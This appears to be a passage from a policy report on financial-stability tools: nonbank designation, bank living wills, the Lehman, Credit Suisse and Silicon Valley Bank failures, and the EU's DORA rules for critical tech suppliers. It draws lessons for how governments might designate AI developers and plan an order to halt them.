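The Council has rewritten its approach with each change of administration. In December 2019, under President Trump, it decided to address risky activities across the industry first and designate individual companies only as a last resort. It also promised to estimate how likely a company was to become distressed, and to designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. In November 2023, under President Biden, it dropped these conditions so that it could act more easily.

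In March 2026, during Trump's second term, the Council proposed restoring most of the 2019 approach. The proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would also raise the threshold for designation. A threat would have to be able to inflict "severe damage" on the broader economy, while the 2023 standard required a substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the cost-benefit analysis would be consistent with the MetLife ruling. The Council would also treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as a possible risk to financial stability.

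Under a new step, the Council would follow its preliminary evaluation of a company by identifying what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat before any designation. GE Capital had to work out for itself how to get its designation lifted. The new step could also be useful for AI. A regulator could tell a developer to test how its customers would switch to other suppliers, and designate the developer only if it failed to do so.

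The Council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, and the comment period ended on 14 May. On 15 July the Council was still working on a final version, and it does not appear to have issued one since, so the 2023 guidance remains in force.

Easier rules did not lead to new designations. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee that handles designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. The 2023 guidance was in force for only the last eight months of that period, which is little time for a process that took 17 months with MetLife, but no designation followed later either. The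 Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that regulators had rarely used the alternative of regulating activities. The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under review.

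## Living wills for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires large banks and designated non-banks to write a living will, a plan for how the company could fail without a rescue. Much of the case for such plans comes from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which had none.

### What went wrong at Lehman

Lehman was the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States when its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed American banks, found that Lehman began work on an orderly wind-down only in its last days (FDIC, 2011). The plan would have taken six months and assumed help from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but the day before the filing, the New York Fed refused to lend.

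The group had about 7,000 legal entities in 50 countries, according to *Resolving Cross-Border Financial Institutions* (2014). Fleming and Sarkar, economists at the New York Fed, count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, presumably because they use a narrower definition. In practice the group ran as one business. A client could trade with one Lehman company without knowing that the trade was on another's books.

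Lehman also kept nearly all of its cash at the parent company, which filed for bankruptcy before sending money back to its subsidiaries. Subsidiaries that had been working normally on Friday could not pay their bills on Monday. In London, administrators from the accounting firm PwC struggled to find money even for the staff canteen.

Lehman's records were just as hard to separate. The group used more than 2,600 software systems, many of them outdated and poorly documented. Barclays bought the American business within days and received most of the systems for trading, valuation and accounting. It then mixed its own confidential data into some of them, so Lehman companies elsewhere struggled to work out what they owned and owed. The technology behind one American business also went to the wrong buyer.

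Lehman's European arm turned out to be solvent, with a surplus of £5 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Decoding a debt matrix* (2018). It failed mainly because the rest of the group stopped funding it. The administrators of the American bankruptcy estimated that the lack of preparation wasted at least $75 billion, though this was a rough figure made while they were still working on the case.

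Inside the United States, the damage spread instead through Lehman's lenders. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt and had to cut its share price below $1. Investors pulled about $310 billion out of American money market funds that week, until the Treasury guaranteed the funds. Lehman's failure therefore spread both through services that stopped and through lenders who could not bear the loss, and regulators have since tried to deal with both.

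### What a plan must contain

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires a company to show how it could fail quickly and in an orderly way under ordinary bankruptcy law, without serious harm to American financial stability. The eight largest American banks file a plan every two years, and other large banks every three. Each plan has a public part and a confidential part.

| Part of the plan | What the bank has to work out | The problem at Lehman |
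|---|---|---|
| Critical functions | Which of its services the wider economy could not suddenly do without | Few people realised how much share trading in London ran through the firm |
| Legal structure | Which company in the group does what, and whether fewer companies would do | Clients' trades sat in companies they had not dealt with |
| Funding in failure | How much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need, and where it would come from | The parent held the cash |
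| Shared services | Which staff, software and contracts several subsidiaries rely on | Barclays acquired systems that the other subsidiaries needed |
| Obstacles | What else could block an orderly failure, and what the bank has done about it | Trading partners could cancel contracts once the parent failed |

A critical function is a service, such as payment processing, whose sudden loss would harm the wider economy. Once a bank has identified these functions, it can plan to give up its other businesses. The plans name businesses that the bank could sell and others that it could close over time.

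### From Friday evening to Monday morning

The eight largest American banks all have the same plan for failure, which regulators call single point of entry. Only the parent company would fail, and the subsidiaries that hold deposits, make payments and trade would stay open under a new owner.

The living will describes how the parent would do this by filing for bankruptcy. If bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, the government can instead take over the parent under Title II of the same Act. This is a form of resolution, in which a public authority winds down or restructures a failing company outside ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains the steps. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had not used this power as of September 2024, so the timetable below is an illustration.

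Before the weekend, the bank compares its cash and capital with warning levels that it set in advance. When it crosses one, managers must alert the board and the regulators. The timing matters because the board can't carry out the plan if it waits for a recovery until the cash is gone. The Bank of England, which would handle the failure of a British bank, tries to give itself three months to prepare but accepts that it may get less, according to its *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026).

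On Friday evening, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each vote, by two-thirds, to recommend a takeover. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President. If the bank's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. It may review only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company is a financial company and is failing or about to fail. MetLife's challenge to its designation was decided under the same standard, but the ruling came 15 months after the Council's decision. A government that wanted an order halting an AI developer to take effect within days would need court review as short and narrow as the review of bank takeovers.

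**On Saturday**, the FDIC takes control of the parent and moves its assets, including its ownership of the subsidiaries, into a new company called a bridge company. The parent's shares and unsecured bonds stay with the old company, and their holders will absorb the losses. The FDIC appoints a new board and chief executive, while most other employees keep their jobs.

On Sunday, the bridge company puts capital into the subsidiaries that lost money, mostly by cancelling debts they owed the parent. If private lenders hold back, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury, up to 10% of the group's total assets at first and more later under an agreed repayment schedule. If the failed company's assets do not cover the loan, other large financial companies have to pay the rest.

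On Monday morning, branches open and payments go through. The main danger now comes from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the oil price. Many of these contracts let one side cancel if the company guaranteeing the other side goes bankrupt. Lehman's parent had guaranteed its subsidiaries' contracts, so its bankruptcy let trading partners cancel them in a rush. Title II suspends the right to cancel for one business day while the FDIC transfers the guarantees to the bridge company. After that, partners can no longer cancel on the grounds of the failure.

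The statutory pause does not apply in an ordinary bankruptcy, and a foreign court might have ignored it. In 2017 American regulators therefore adopted rules requiring the largest banks to write a pause into the contracts themselves.

The FDIC expects to need at least nine months to value the failed company and give its former bondholders shares in the company or companies that replace it. The Bank of England would instead keep the failed company in existence and write down its shares and bonds.

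### How bondholders refill the bank

To open on Monday, the bank needs enough loss-absorbing capacity for the authorities to write down or convert into new shares. The Federal Reserve requires the largest American banks to hold loss-absorbing capacity of at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. Long-term debt alone must be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, plus the bank's surcharge. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge would need $180 billion before buffers, including at least $80 billion of long-term debt. A separate requirement based on the bank's total exposures can be higher.

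These amounts are large because the bank needs capital both to absorb the losses and to get back up to its minimum capital afterwards. The Bank of England calculates its own requirement by adding an amount for each.

Suppose a banking group has $150 billion of assets, which count as $100 billion after risk-weighting. Its subsidiary bank owes $130 billion to depositors and other creditors. The parent has issued $10 billion of bonds and lent the proceeds to the subsidiary, and shareholders own the remaining $10 billion. The group then loses $12 billion on bad loans.

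| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 150 | 138 | 138 |
| Deposits and other debts of the subsidiary | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| The parent's bonds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 10 | −2 | 8 |

After the loss, the group owes $2 billion more than it owns. On Sunday the bridge company cancels the $10 billion the subsidiary owes it, which leaves the subsidiary with $8 billion of equity, or 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The old shareholders lose everything. The bondholders eventually exchange claims of $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, a loss of $2 billion, and depositors lose nothing.

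The group had $20 billion of loss-absorbing capacity, but it could not have lost all of it and still reopened on Monday. A $17 billion loss would have left $3 billion of equity, and customers would probably have kept withdrawing their money. If the bank needs about $8 billion to reopen credibly, it can lose at most $12 billion. Wilmarth objects, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, that the parent's shareholders and bondholders cannot supply enough of this capacity and that taxpayers may still end up paying. Whether Wilmarth is right depends on how large the losses are when the authorities act, which is another reason the early warning levels matter.

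It also matters who owns the bonds. The Reserve Primary Fund had made short-term loans to Lehman's parent and could not afford a loss. The rules now bar the parents of the largest American banks from issuing short-term debt to outsiders, and limit how much of one another's loss-absorbing debt these banks may hold.

### How regulators judge the plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. If they find a shortcoming, the bank must fix it in its next plan. A deficiency is more serious. It means the plan is not credible, and the bank must submit a corrected version by a deadline. If the corrected version also fails, the agencies can demand more capital or cash, restrict the bank's growth or activities, and eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

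In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the living wills of five of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Four of them had fixed their plans by December. Wells Fargo had corrected one of its three deficiencies, but not the two concerning shared services and its legal structure. The agencies barred it from setting up new foreign banking entities or buying non-bank companies, and threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after Wells Fargo revised its plan again.

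The reviewers have more recently concentrated on derivatives. They found weaknesses in the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, mostly in how the banks would unwind these contracts. All four have since dealt with the problem, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The same review covered the 2025 plans of the eight largest banks and 56 foreign ones and found no shortcomings or deficiencies.

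In September 2026 the agencies finished reviewing another 15 banks. They doubted that American Express's plan was feasible but again found no formal deficiency (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

The agencies rejected five of the eight largest banks' plans in 2016 and none in 2026. The banks have had ten years to improve, which probably explains much of the change, but the reviewers have also changed, and some now doubt the exercise. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the May letters, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). In January, he had already questioned the value and legality of many of the requirements, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

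### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American banks write two kinds of plan for their own failure. The living will covers the whole group and assumes bankruptcy. A separate FDIC rule requires large insured banks to write a plan for the bank alone, which the FDIC would use to take it over. So far regulators have relaxed only the bank-level plan. In April 2025 the FDIC waived parts of its rule, so banks no longer had to build their plans around a bridge bank or analyse hypothetical failures at length, and the FDIC stopped judging whether the plans were credible. Travis Hill, its chairman, explained in the FDIC's *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) that the agency would rather sell a failed bank over a weekend than run it.

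In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to go further by raising the filing threshold from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which would release 16 of the 48 banks that now file, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). According to Seay (2026), the remaining banks would supply less than half as much information. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the FDIC has also excused banks from filing under the present rule in October 2026 and in 2027. A companion proposal would let large banks pay lower deposit insurance premiums if they opt in to measures that prepare them for a takeover.

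The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal does not change the living wills under section 165(d). They may still change, because the FDIC expects to discuss reconsidering parts of the living will process with the Federal Reserve, according to *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*.

### Did the plans change the banks?

In its 2024 overview, the FDIC credits living wills with several changes at the largest banks. The banks have fewer legal entities and simpler chains of ownership. When they reorganise, they now consider how the change would affect an orderly failure, whereas they used to think mainly about tax and compliance. They have also identified businesses they could sell, and all eight banks had adopted the single-point-of-entry strategy by 2019.

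This evidence comes from an agency assessing changes it had required. The FDIC does not say how many entities the banks closed, or how many they would have closed anyway to save money. Some of the biggest improvements, such as the loss-absorbing debt, came from separate rules. Wells Fargo is a clearer example, since the agencies rejected its plan over specific faults, restricted its growth, and lifted the restrictions once they judged that it had fixed the faults.

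Critics reply that much of the effort produces only paperwork. Hill has complained for years about "lengthy narrative plans" that do not concentrate on what the FDIC would need in a failure. His complaint is about the bank-level plans, but it also applies to living wills. No bank can foresee which of its businesses will lose the money or what markets will look like when it fails, so a detailed plan for one failure may be useless in another.

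The government's own plan is open to a similar criticism. The FDIC had promised certainty, but the analysis firm FedFin (2024) noted that the agency's overview leaves open how it would handle creditors' claims, and that the options have very different consequences. Foreign regulators could also upset the plan. *Resolving Cross-Border Financial Institutions* argues that they will probably seize a failing bank's local assets unless they trust the home country to protect their residents. The cash that the plan relies on would then be stuck abroad.

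When releasing the overview, Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded that questions would remain until the agency had carried out such a resolution (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). A partial test had come in March 2023.

The paperwork objection is strongest against the parts of a plan that predict how a failure will unfold, and much weaker against the changes a bank makes while writing the plan. A simpler legal structure helps in almost any failure, including one nobody imagined.

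### Finding hidden dependencies before a crisis

The search for hidden dependencies is the part of a living will that would carry over best to other industries. A bank has to identify the companies that run each critical function and the staff, software, outside suppliers, payment systems and cash that the function relies on. It then asks whether the function would still have each of these the day after the parent company failed.

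Suppose a bank's payments business has its own licence and plenty of capital, so it looks able to survive alone. While preparing its living will, the bank finds that a sister company in London owns the business's fraud-checking software, the parent employs the engineers who maintain it, and the datacentre supplier can cancel its contract if any company in the group goes bankrupt. These dependencies don't matter on an ordinary day, but if the group failed, any one of them could stop payments across the country.

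The bank can remove all three dependencies in advance. It moves the software and the engineers into a separate service company, which sells its work to the rest of the group under proper contracts. It renegotiates the datacentre contract so that the supplier can no longer end it because of a bankruptcy elsewhere in the group. It also gives the service company enough money to operate without the parent. The agencies recommend six months' worth, so a company that costs $200 million a month to run would need $1.2 billion.

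The largest American banks have done much of this, according to the FDIC. They have set prices and terms for services that one part of the group provides to another, and rewritten important supplier contracts so that they continue if the bank fails. They have also planned how to keep essential staff and stay connected to payment systems.

These repairs cost less before a failure than after one. A supplier renewing a contract with a healthy bank has little reason to refuse a clause about bankruptcy, but it can demand a high price once the bank has failed and cannot operate without its services. Lehman's administrators had to negotiate with Barclays for access to information about the companies they were administering.

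A bank can still miss a dependency that nobody wrote down. Hill wants the FDIC to rely less on static plans and more on testing what banks can do, such as how quickly they can assemble the information a buyer would need. These tests would not reveal every dependency, but they would expose a missing system or an absent expert sooner than a written description would.

The search is useful beyond banking because it does not depend on why a company stopped. Loss-absorbing debt and the capital surcharge would not help the customers of a solvent developer ordered to halt. But a living will protects a critical function while the company behind it fails, whereas an order to halt an AI model may have to stop the function itself. In that case, customers would have to do much of the searching themselves, because a developer cannot see every product others have built on its model.

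## The bank rescues of March 2023

In March 2023 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse became the first bank on the global list to face imminent resolution, according to the Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability. The regulator had a restructuring order ready to sign. Over one weekend the authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with public money behind the deal. The same month, the US government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list.

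### A bank with full marks for planning

Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Lessons from the Collapse of Credit Suisse* notes that Credit Suisse was one of the 30 banks on the November 2022 list. Its parent company had issued loss-absorbing debt. A separately licensed subsidiary held the Swiss deposits, short-term loans and payments, so that these critical functions could continue if the rest of the group went bankrupt. In Switzerland the bank plans how to keep such functions going, while the regulator, FINMA, writes the resolution plan for the whole group. Five weeks after the rescue, FINMA published a review of the period before it. The review gave Credit Suisse full marks for resolution planning, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

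Credit Suisse's business was in much worse shape than the planning. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) puts the bank's total loss for 2012 to 2022 at CHF 32.3 billion. The bank paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses over the same years. It still reported enough capital, partly because FINMA had agreed in 2017 to let its main operating company count an extra amount towards regulatory capital. Without this amount, that company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum.

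In October 2022 a tweet about trouble at an unnamed international bank set off a run on Credit Suisse. Customers withdrew CHF 138 billion in three months, more than a third of the bank's deposits, according to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA. FINMA began drafting a restructuring order, and in November about 70 officials from several countries worked through its likely effect on the bank's accounts. FINMA also pressed the bank to prepare for an emergency sale. The bank passed up emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, three times that autumn, partly because it feared the stigma of having to disclose them.

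### From Wednesday to Sunday

| March 2023 | Deposits withdrawn (CHF billion) | New central bank loans (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 | 1.6 | – |
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 | – |
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | – |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | 48 |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | 20 |
| Monday 20 | – | 100 |

On Wednesday 15 March the chairman of Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, ruled out investing more. Credit Suisse's share price fell 30%. At noon the Swiss finance minister met the heads of the central bank and FINMA, and they gave themselves until Sunday evening, before markets reopened, to find a solution. At 4 pm officials met UBS in Zurich, and UBS's chairman presented a page of conditions. At about 9 pm Credit Suisse asked the central bank for emergency loans.

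The central bank lent CHF 48 billion on Thursday, but customers withdrew more than on any other day that week. That afternoon the Federal Council, the Swiss government, used emergency powers to let the central bank lend Credit Suisse more than its usable collateral would cover, with a state guarantee on part of the lending. The rules took effect at 7 pm, but the government did not publish them until Sunday.

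According to FINMA, Credit Suisse would have been insolvent by midday on Friday without another CHF 20 billion. Officials told its leaders that their two options were liquidation and a takeover by UBS. That afternoon Euroclear, which settles securities trades, stopped using the bank for payments in Swiss francs.

On Saturday Credit Suisse proposed the asset manager BlackRock as a buyer, but BlackRock declined. UBS agreed in principle to the takeover in the early afternoon, and towards evening the government agreed to cover some of UBS's possible losses. Credit Suisse took no direct part in these talks, and its chairman learned only that evening that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion. By then FINMA's restructuring order was ready to sign, and FINMA's chair had asked Sergio Ermotti, a former head of UBS, whether he would run the restructured bank.

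Overnight, Credit Suisse wrote to the officials that the terms were unacceptable. On Sunday morning the officials answered that without a deal the bank would have to go into liquidation, but suggested that the price could rise. Credit Suisse's treasury department estimated that the bank would need about CHF 100 billion in cash to start the week. The government offered bigger guarantees if UBS paid more, and seriously considered forcing the merger. The two banks agreed to a deal in the afternoon, a parliamentary committee sent its approval of the guarantees at 5.47 pm, and all the parties held a press conference at 7.30 pm.

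Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. On FINMA's orders, the bank wrote off CHF 16.5 billion of its riskiest bonds, whose terms allowed this if the state stepped in. In an ordinary failure, shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything, and by December 2023 about 2,500 bondholders had joined appeals against the write-off. The state and the central bank had made CHF 257 billion available, including a guarantee of up to CHF 9 billion for UBS's losses, and the central bank had lent CHF 168 billion. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it.

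### Why the plan stayed in the drawer

FINMA's restructuring plan for Credit Suisse would have wiped out the shareholders and the riskiest bonds and turned the parent company's other bonds into shares, adding about CHF 73 billion of capital. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) estimates that the bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 13.5% for the group in mid-2022. The bank therefore had plenty of loss-absorbing debt, and the foreign authorities involved confirmed they were ready to support the restructuring.

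The restructuring would have cancelled debt by turning bonds into shares, but it would not have brought in cash to pay depositors who wanted their money. Either solution therefore required huge state-backed loans, and Switzerland had no standing law for them. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such a backstop in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank had wanted one by 2018, but the government settled the main features of a bill only in 2022. The investigation committee considers the government's reluctance the crucial reason why the authorities lacked tools that other countries had.

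FINMA says it preferred a merger mainly because it would inspire more confidence and carry less risk. Customers would trust UBS at once but might not trust a bank that the state had just restructured. Banks merge often, but no country had restructured a global bank by converting its bonds on this scale, and markets were nervous. If a merger failed, the loss-absorbing debt would still be intact, while a failed restructuring would leave only bankruptcy.

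The last two of these arguments would apply in almost any crisis, because a plan that nobody has used is always untested and keeping a last resort in reserve is always safer. An authority that accepts both arguments will avoid using its plan whenever a buyer exists.

American law also made it harder to convert the bonds into shares. US investors held many of the bonds, so the conversion counted as a sale that needed registration or an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to comply with the law, but the Commission's staff thought the necessary disclosures would be difficult to prepare in a weekend.

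BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) recounts that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. The investigation committee is fairly certain that the Swiss believed their foreign counterparts wanted a quick merger and expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse were liquidated. But that fear was about liquidation, and the same counterparts had agreed to the restructuring.

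Nobody can establish how badly markets would have reacted to the restructuring. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, who said that the market had mostly expected a restructuring. Most people interviewed by the Swiss expert group considered a global crisis much less likely than the central bank and the finance ministry did. Both groups of interviewees were judging the danger after it had passed, and none of them would have been held responsible for a mistake.

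FINMA maintains that it would have carried out the restructuring if the merger talks had failed. But after 79 hearings, the investigation committee could not determine what the authorities would have done. The restructuring, temporary state ownership and a forced sale were all possible, and the officials apparently had not agreed on a fallback. Ministers were poorly informed. A working group had been estimating the economic cost of each option since January, but the full government did not hear the results until 18 March, and then only orally.

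### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, which would have given it roughly 20 points for size under the Basel method, far below the average of 130 that puts a bank on the list. It filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank failed. The bank did not have to hold loss-absorbing debt.

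On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after, together more than three-quarters of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday 10 March. The FDIC at first promised full access only to insured deposits, with a partial payment on the rest within a week.

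By Sunday the government had changed course. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, but allows an exception when doing so would seriously harm the economy. The exception needs the same approvals as a Title II takeover. The government used it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which had failed that Sunday, and protected all deposits at both. The FDIC estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at $15.8 billion, which other banks had to cover through a special charge. Shareholders lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs.

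The Financial Stability Board concludes that the government acted more because other banks had similar businesses and sources of funding than because of the two banks' size. Depositors elsewhere could see that their own bank resembled one that had just failed. The Basel measures do not include resemblance, which would be hard to add because it becomes dangerous only after one bank's failure reveals which weakness matters. Similarly, if a government halted a small AI developer because of a flaw in its training method, customers of larger developers that used the same method would have reason to worry.

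The list was therefore a poor predictor of where the government would intervene, but the power to intervene did not depend on it. The same division makes sense for AI. Designation can determine which developers must prepare for a halt, while officials can order any developer to halt. The drawback is that officials will sometimes have to act on a company that has prepared nothing, as the FDIC did.

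Britain also departed from its plan. On Friday 10 March, the Bank of England announced that it intended to let the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank enter insolvency, because the subsidiary had no critical functions. The announcement attracted buyers, and by Monday the Bank of England had used its resolution powers to transfer the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, a better outcome than the closure it had been publicly prepared to accept.

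### Two readings of 2023

On the pessimistic reading, the plans failed, since nobody was willing to use the most important one. *The failure of a global systemically important bank* (2024), a journal article, stresses that the Swiss authorities had worked closely with foreign colleagues to plan the resolution and still chose not to carry it out. The expert group writes that the rescue raised questions about whether the whole regime was viable. Holders of the parent's ordinary loss-absorbing bonds lost nothing, although those bonds existed to pay for such a failure.

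FINMA takes the opposite view. Its chief executive at the time, Urban Angehrn, argued that the authorities had options that did not exist ten years earlier, according to Swissinfo. The Financial Stability Board also considers the framework sound, because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative. Years of planning had simplified the group's legal structure and improved its reporting, which helped the authorities act quickly. During the crisis, FINMA cut the time it needed to launch a restructuring to five days, down from between seven and ten.

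The Board wrote the framework it is judging and consulted the authorities involved, so its praise is somewhat less reliable. UBS also bought the whole group, so the sale made little use of the separation between Credit Suisse's companies. The emergency sale resulted from FINMA's demands during the crisis, which went beyond the bank's recovery plan.

The optimists' best evidence is the bargaining on Sunday morning. Officials could tell Credit Suisse to accept the offer or face liquidation, and the threat was more believable because FINMA had prepared orders for both a restructuring and a bankruptcy. The plan may have worked mainly as a threat. But UBS could see how badly the government wanted to avoid carrying it out, which would have weakened the threat, and UBS obtained a state guarantee.

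The next Swiss banking crisis will be harder to resolve, because UBS is now the country's only global bank and no domestic rival is large enough to rescue it.

### Swiss reforms up to late 2026

Parliament has been debating how much capital UBS must hold against its foreign subsidiaries. When a parent company partly finances its stake in a subsidiary with debt, a fall in the subsidiary's value reduces the parent's own capital. The parent may then be unable to absorb the loss from selling the subsidiary in a crisis, when a sale would help most. If shareholders' equity covers the whole stake, the parent can write the stake down to zero and still meet its capital requirements.

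The government wanted equity to cover 100% of such stakes. On 23 September 2026 the Council of States, the upper house, voted 29 to 16 for 90%, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS estimates that this would raise its main operating company's requirement by about $16 billion, as EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026) reports. Ermotti, who returned to run UBS after the rescue, had called it "bearable" to meet part of the new requirement with the same type of bonds that Credit Suisse wrote off, according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). On 24 November the lower house's economic committee also backed 90%, as *Lex UBS* (2026) reports. The bank's options range from retaining billions in extra capital to shrinking abroad, according to Foy (2026),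 in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*

The capital rule would make UBS less likely to fail and easier to break up, but it would not make ministers more willing to order a restructuring. Other proposals come closer to addressing that problem. FINMA wants plans that account for faster runs and more scenarios, with regular exercises involving all the relevant authorities. The investigation committee wants ministers to receive written documents on important decisions. The bill for a permanent liquidity backstop was still before parliament when the committee reported in December 2024.

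### Who would give the order to halt an AI developer

A government deciding whether to halt an AI developer would share the Swiss authorities' difficulties. It would be uncertain about the danger, worried about customers in other countries, and probably using a new measure. The Swiss could solve their problem and keep the bank's services running by arranging a sale, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous if a rival company bought it. The alternative to the shutdown plan would therefore usually be to do nothing.

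Doing nothing would also be easier with a dangerous AI system than it was in 2023. Withdrawals forced a decision on Credit Suisse, because the bank could not have opened on Monday without help. A dangerous AI system may give no such signal, and experts may disagree about the evidence for weeks. The Swiss authorities did not settle on a fallback between October and March, when withdrawals had slowed. A shutdown plan therefore needs its own deadline. For example, it could list warning signs that require a named official to decide within a set number of hours and to record the reasons for any decision not to act.

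That official should already know how much damage a halt would cause. The Swiss estimates were in draft for weeks before ministers heard them. Foreign governments need the same information in advance, along with an agreement on which services must continue, because they will object at the worst moment. The Swiss had involved American and British authorities for months, which probably explains their support for the restructuring.

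An AI developer can rehearse a shutdown by switching off a model for an hour, finding out what breaks, and switching it back on, whereas nobody can rehearse a real resolution on a healthy bank, because it would wipe out the shareholders. Drills would not settle whether a particular danger justified a halt, but officials would not have to order the first halt during an emergency.

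## The EU's rules for critical technology suppliers to finance (DORA)

A financially sound company can still fail to provide its service because of a software fault, a cyberattack or a government order. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses this risk in finance. It covers 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, trading venues and crypto companies, and regulates how they buy information and communication technology (ICT) from outside suppliers. It also lets European supervisors designate and inspect the suppliers that many of these firms depend on.

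### The register of contracts

Every financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The register separates contracts that support a "critical or important function" from the rest. This term is broader than the critical functions in a living will because it also covers work that matters mainly to the firm itself. The firm must report new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and provide the full register on request. It must also tell the supervisor when it plans to buy ICT services for a critical or important function.

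Similar registers would help a regulator measure how much an economy depends on an AI developer, because customers compile them, while the developer knows only its direct buyers. Registers can still miss much of this dependence. If a bank's accounting program contains a chatbot, the bank may list only the program, and employees who use a public chatbot on their own initiative leave no contract to list.

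### How a supplier gets on the list

Three European supervisors share the job of designation: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks, EIOPA for insurers and pension funds, and ESMA for securities markets. Article 31 gives them four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the assets they hold
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how closely other firms are tied to them
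- how far financial firms rely on it for critical or important functions
- its substitutability, which depends on whether real alternatives exist and on the cost, time and risk of moving to one

The third criterion also covers indirect reliance, where a bank depends on a company it has never dealt with because one of the bank's suppliers subcontracts work to that company.

The European Commission turned the criteria into a two-step test in 2024. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 1*, supervisors normally apply the second step only to suppliers that pass every test in the first. The first step includes the share of financial firms in each category whose critical or important functions the supplier supports, and the share of assets those firms hold, according to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*. The two shares can differ widely, so a supplier that a few giant firms cannot do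 without could look unimportant by number of firms. For example, if a supplier supported critical functions at 50 of 1,000 banks, and those 50 held €20 trillion of the banks' €40 trillion in assets, its share would be 5% by number of banks and 50% by assets.

DORA has no equivalent of Basel's score for banks. Supervisors have more room for judgement, and they class a supplier as either critical or not. A critical supplier pays supervisory fees in proportion to its turnover, but its other duties do not grow as more banks come to rely on it.

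For the first list, the supervisors collected the registers, assessed the suppliers with national authorities, and gave those they judged critical a chance to object, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, the datacentre operator Equinix, the telephone company Orange and the market data company Bloomberg. The supervisors must update the list every year.

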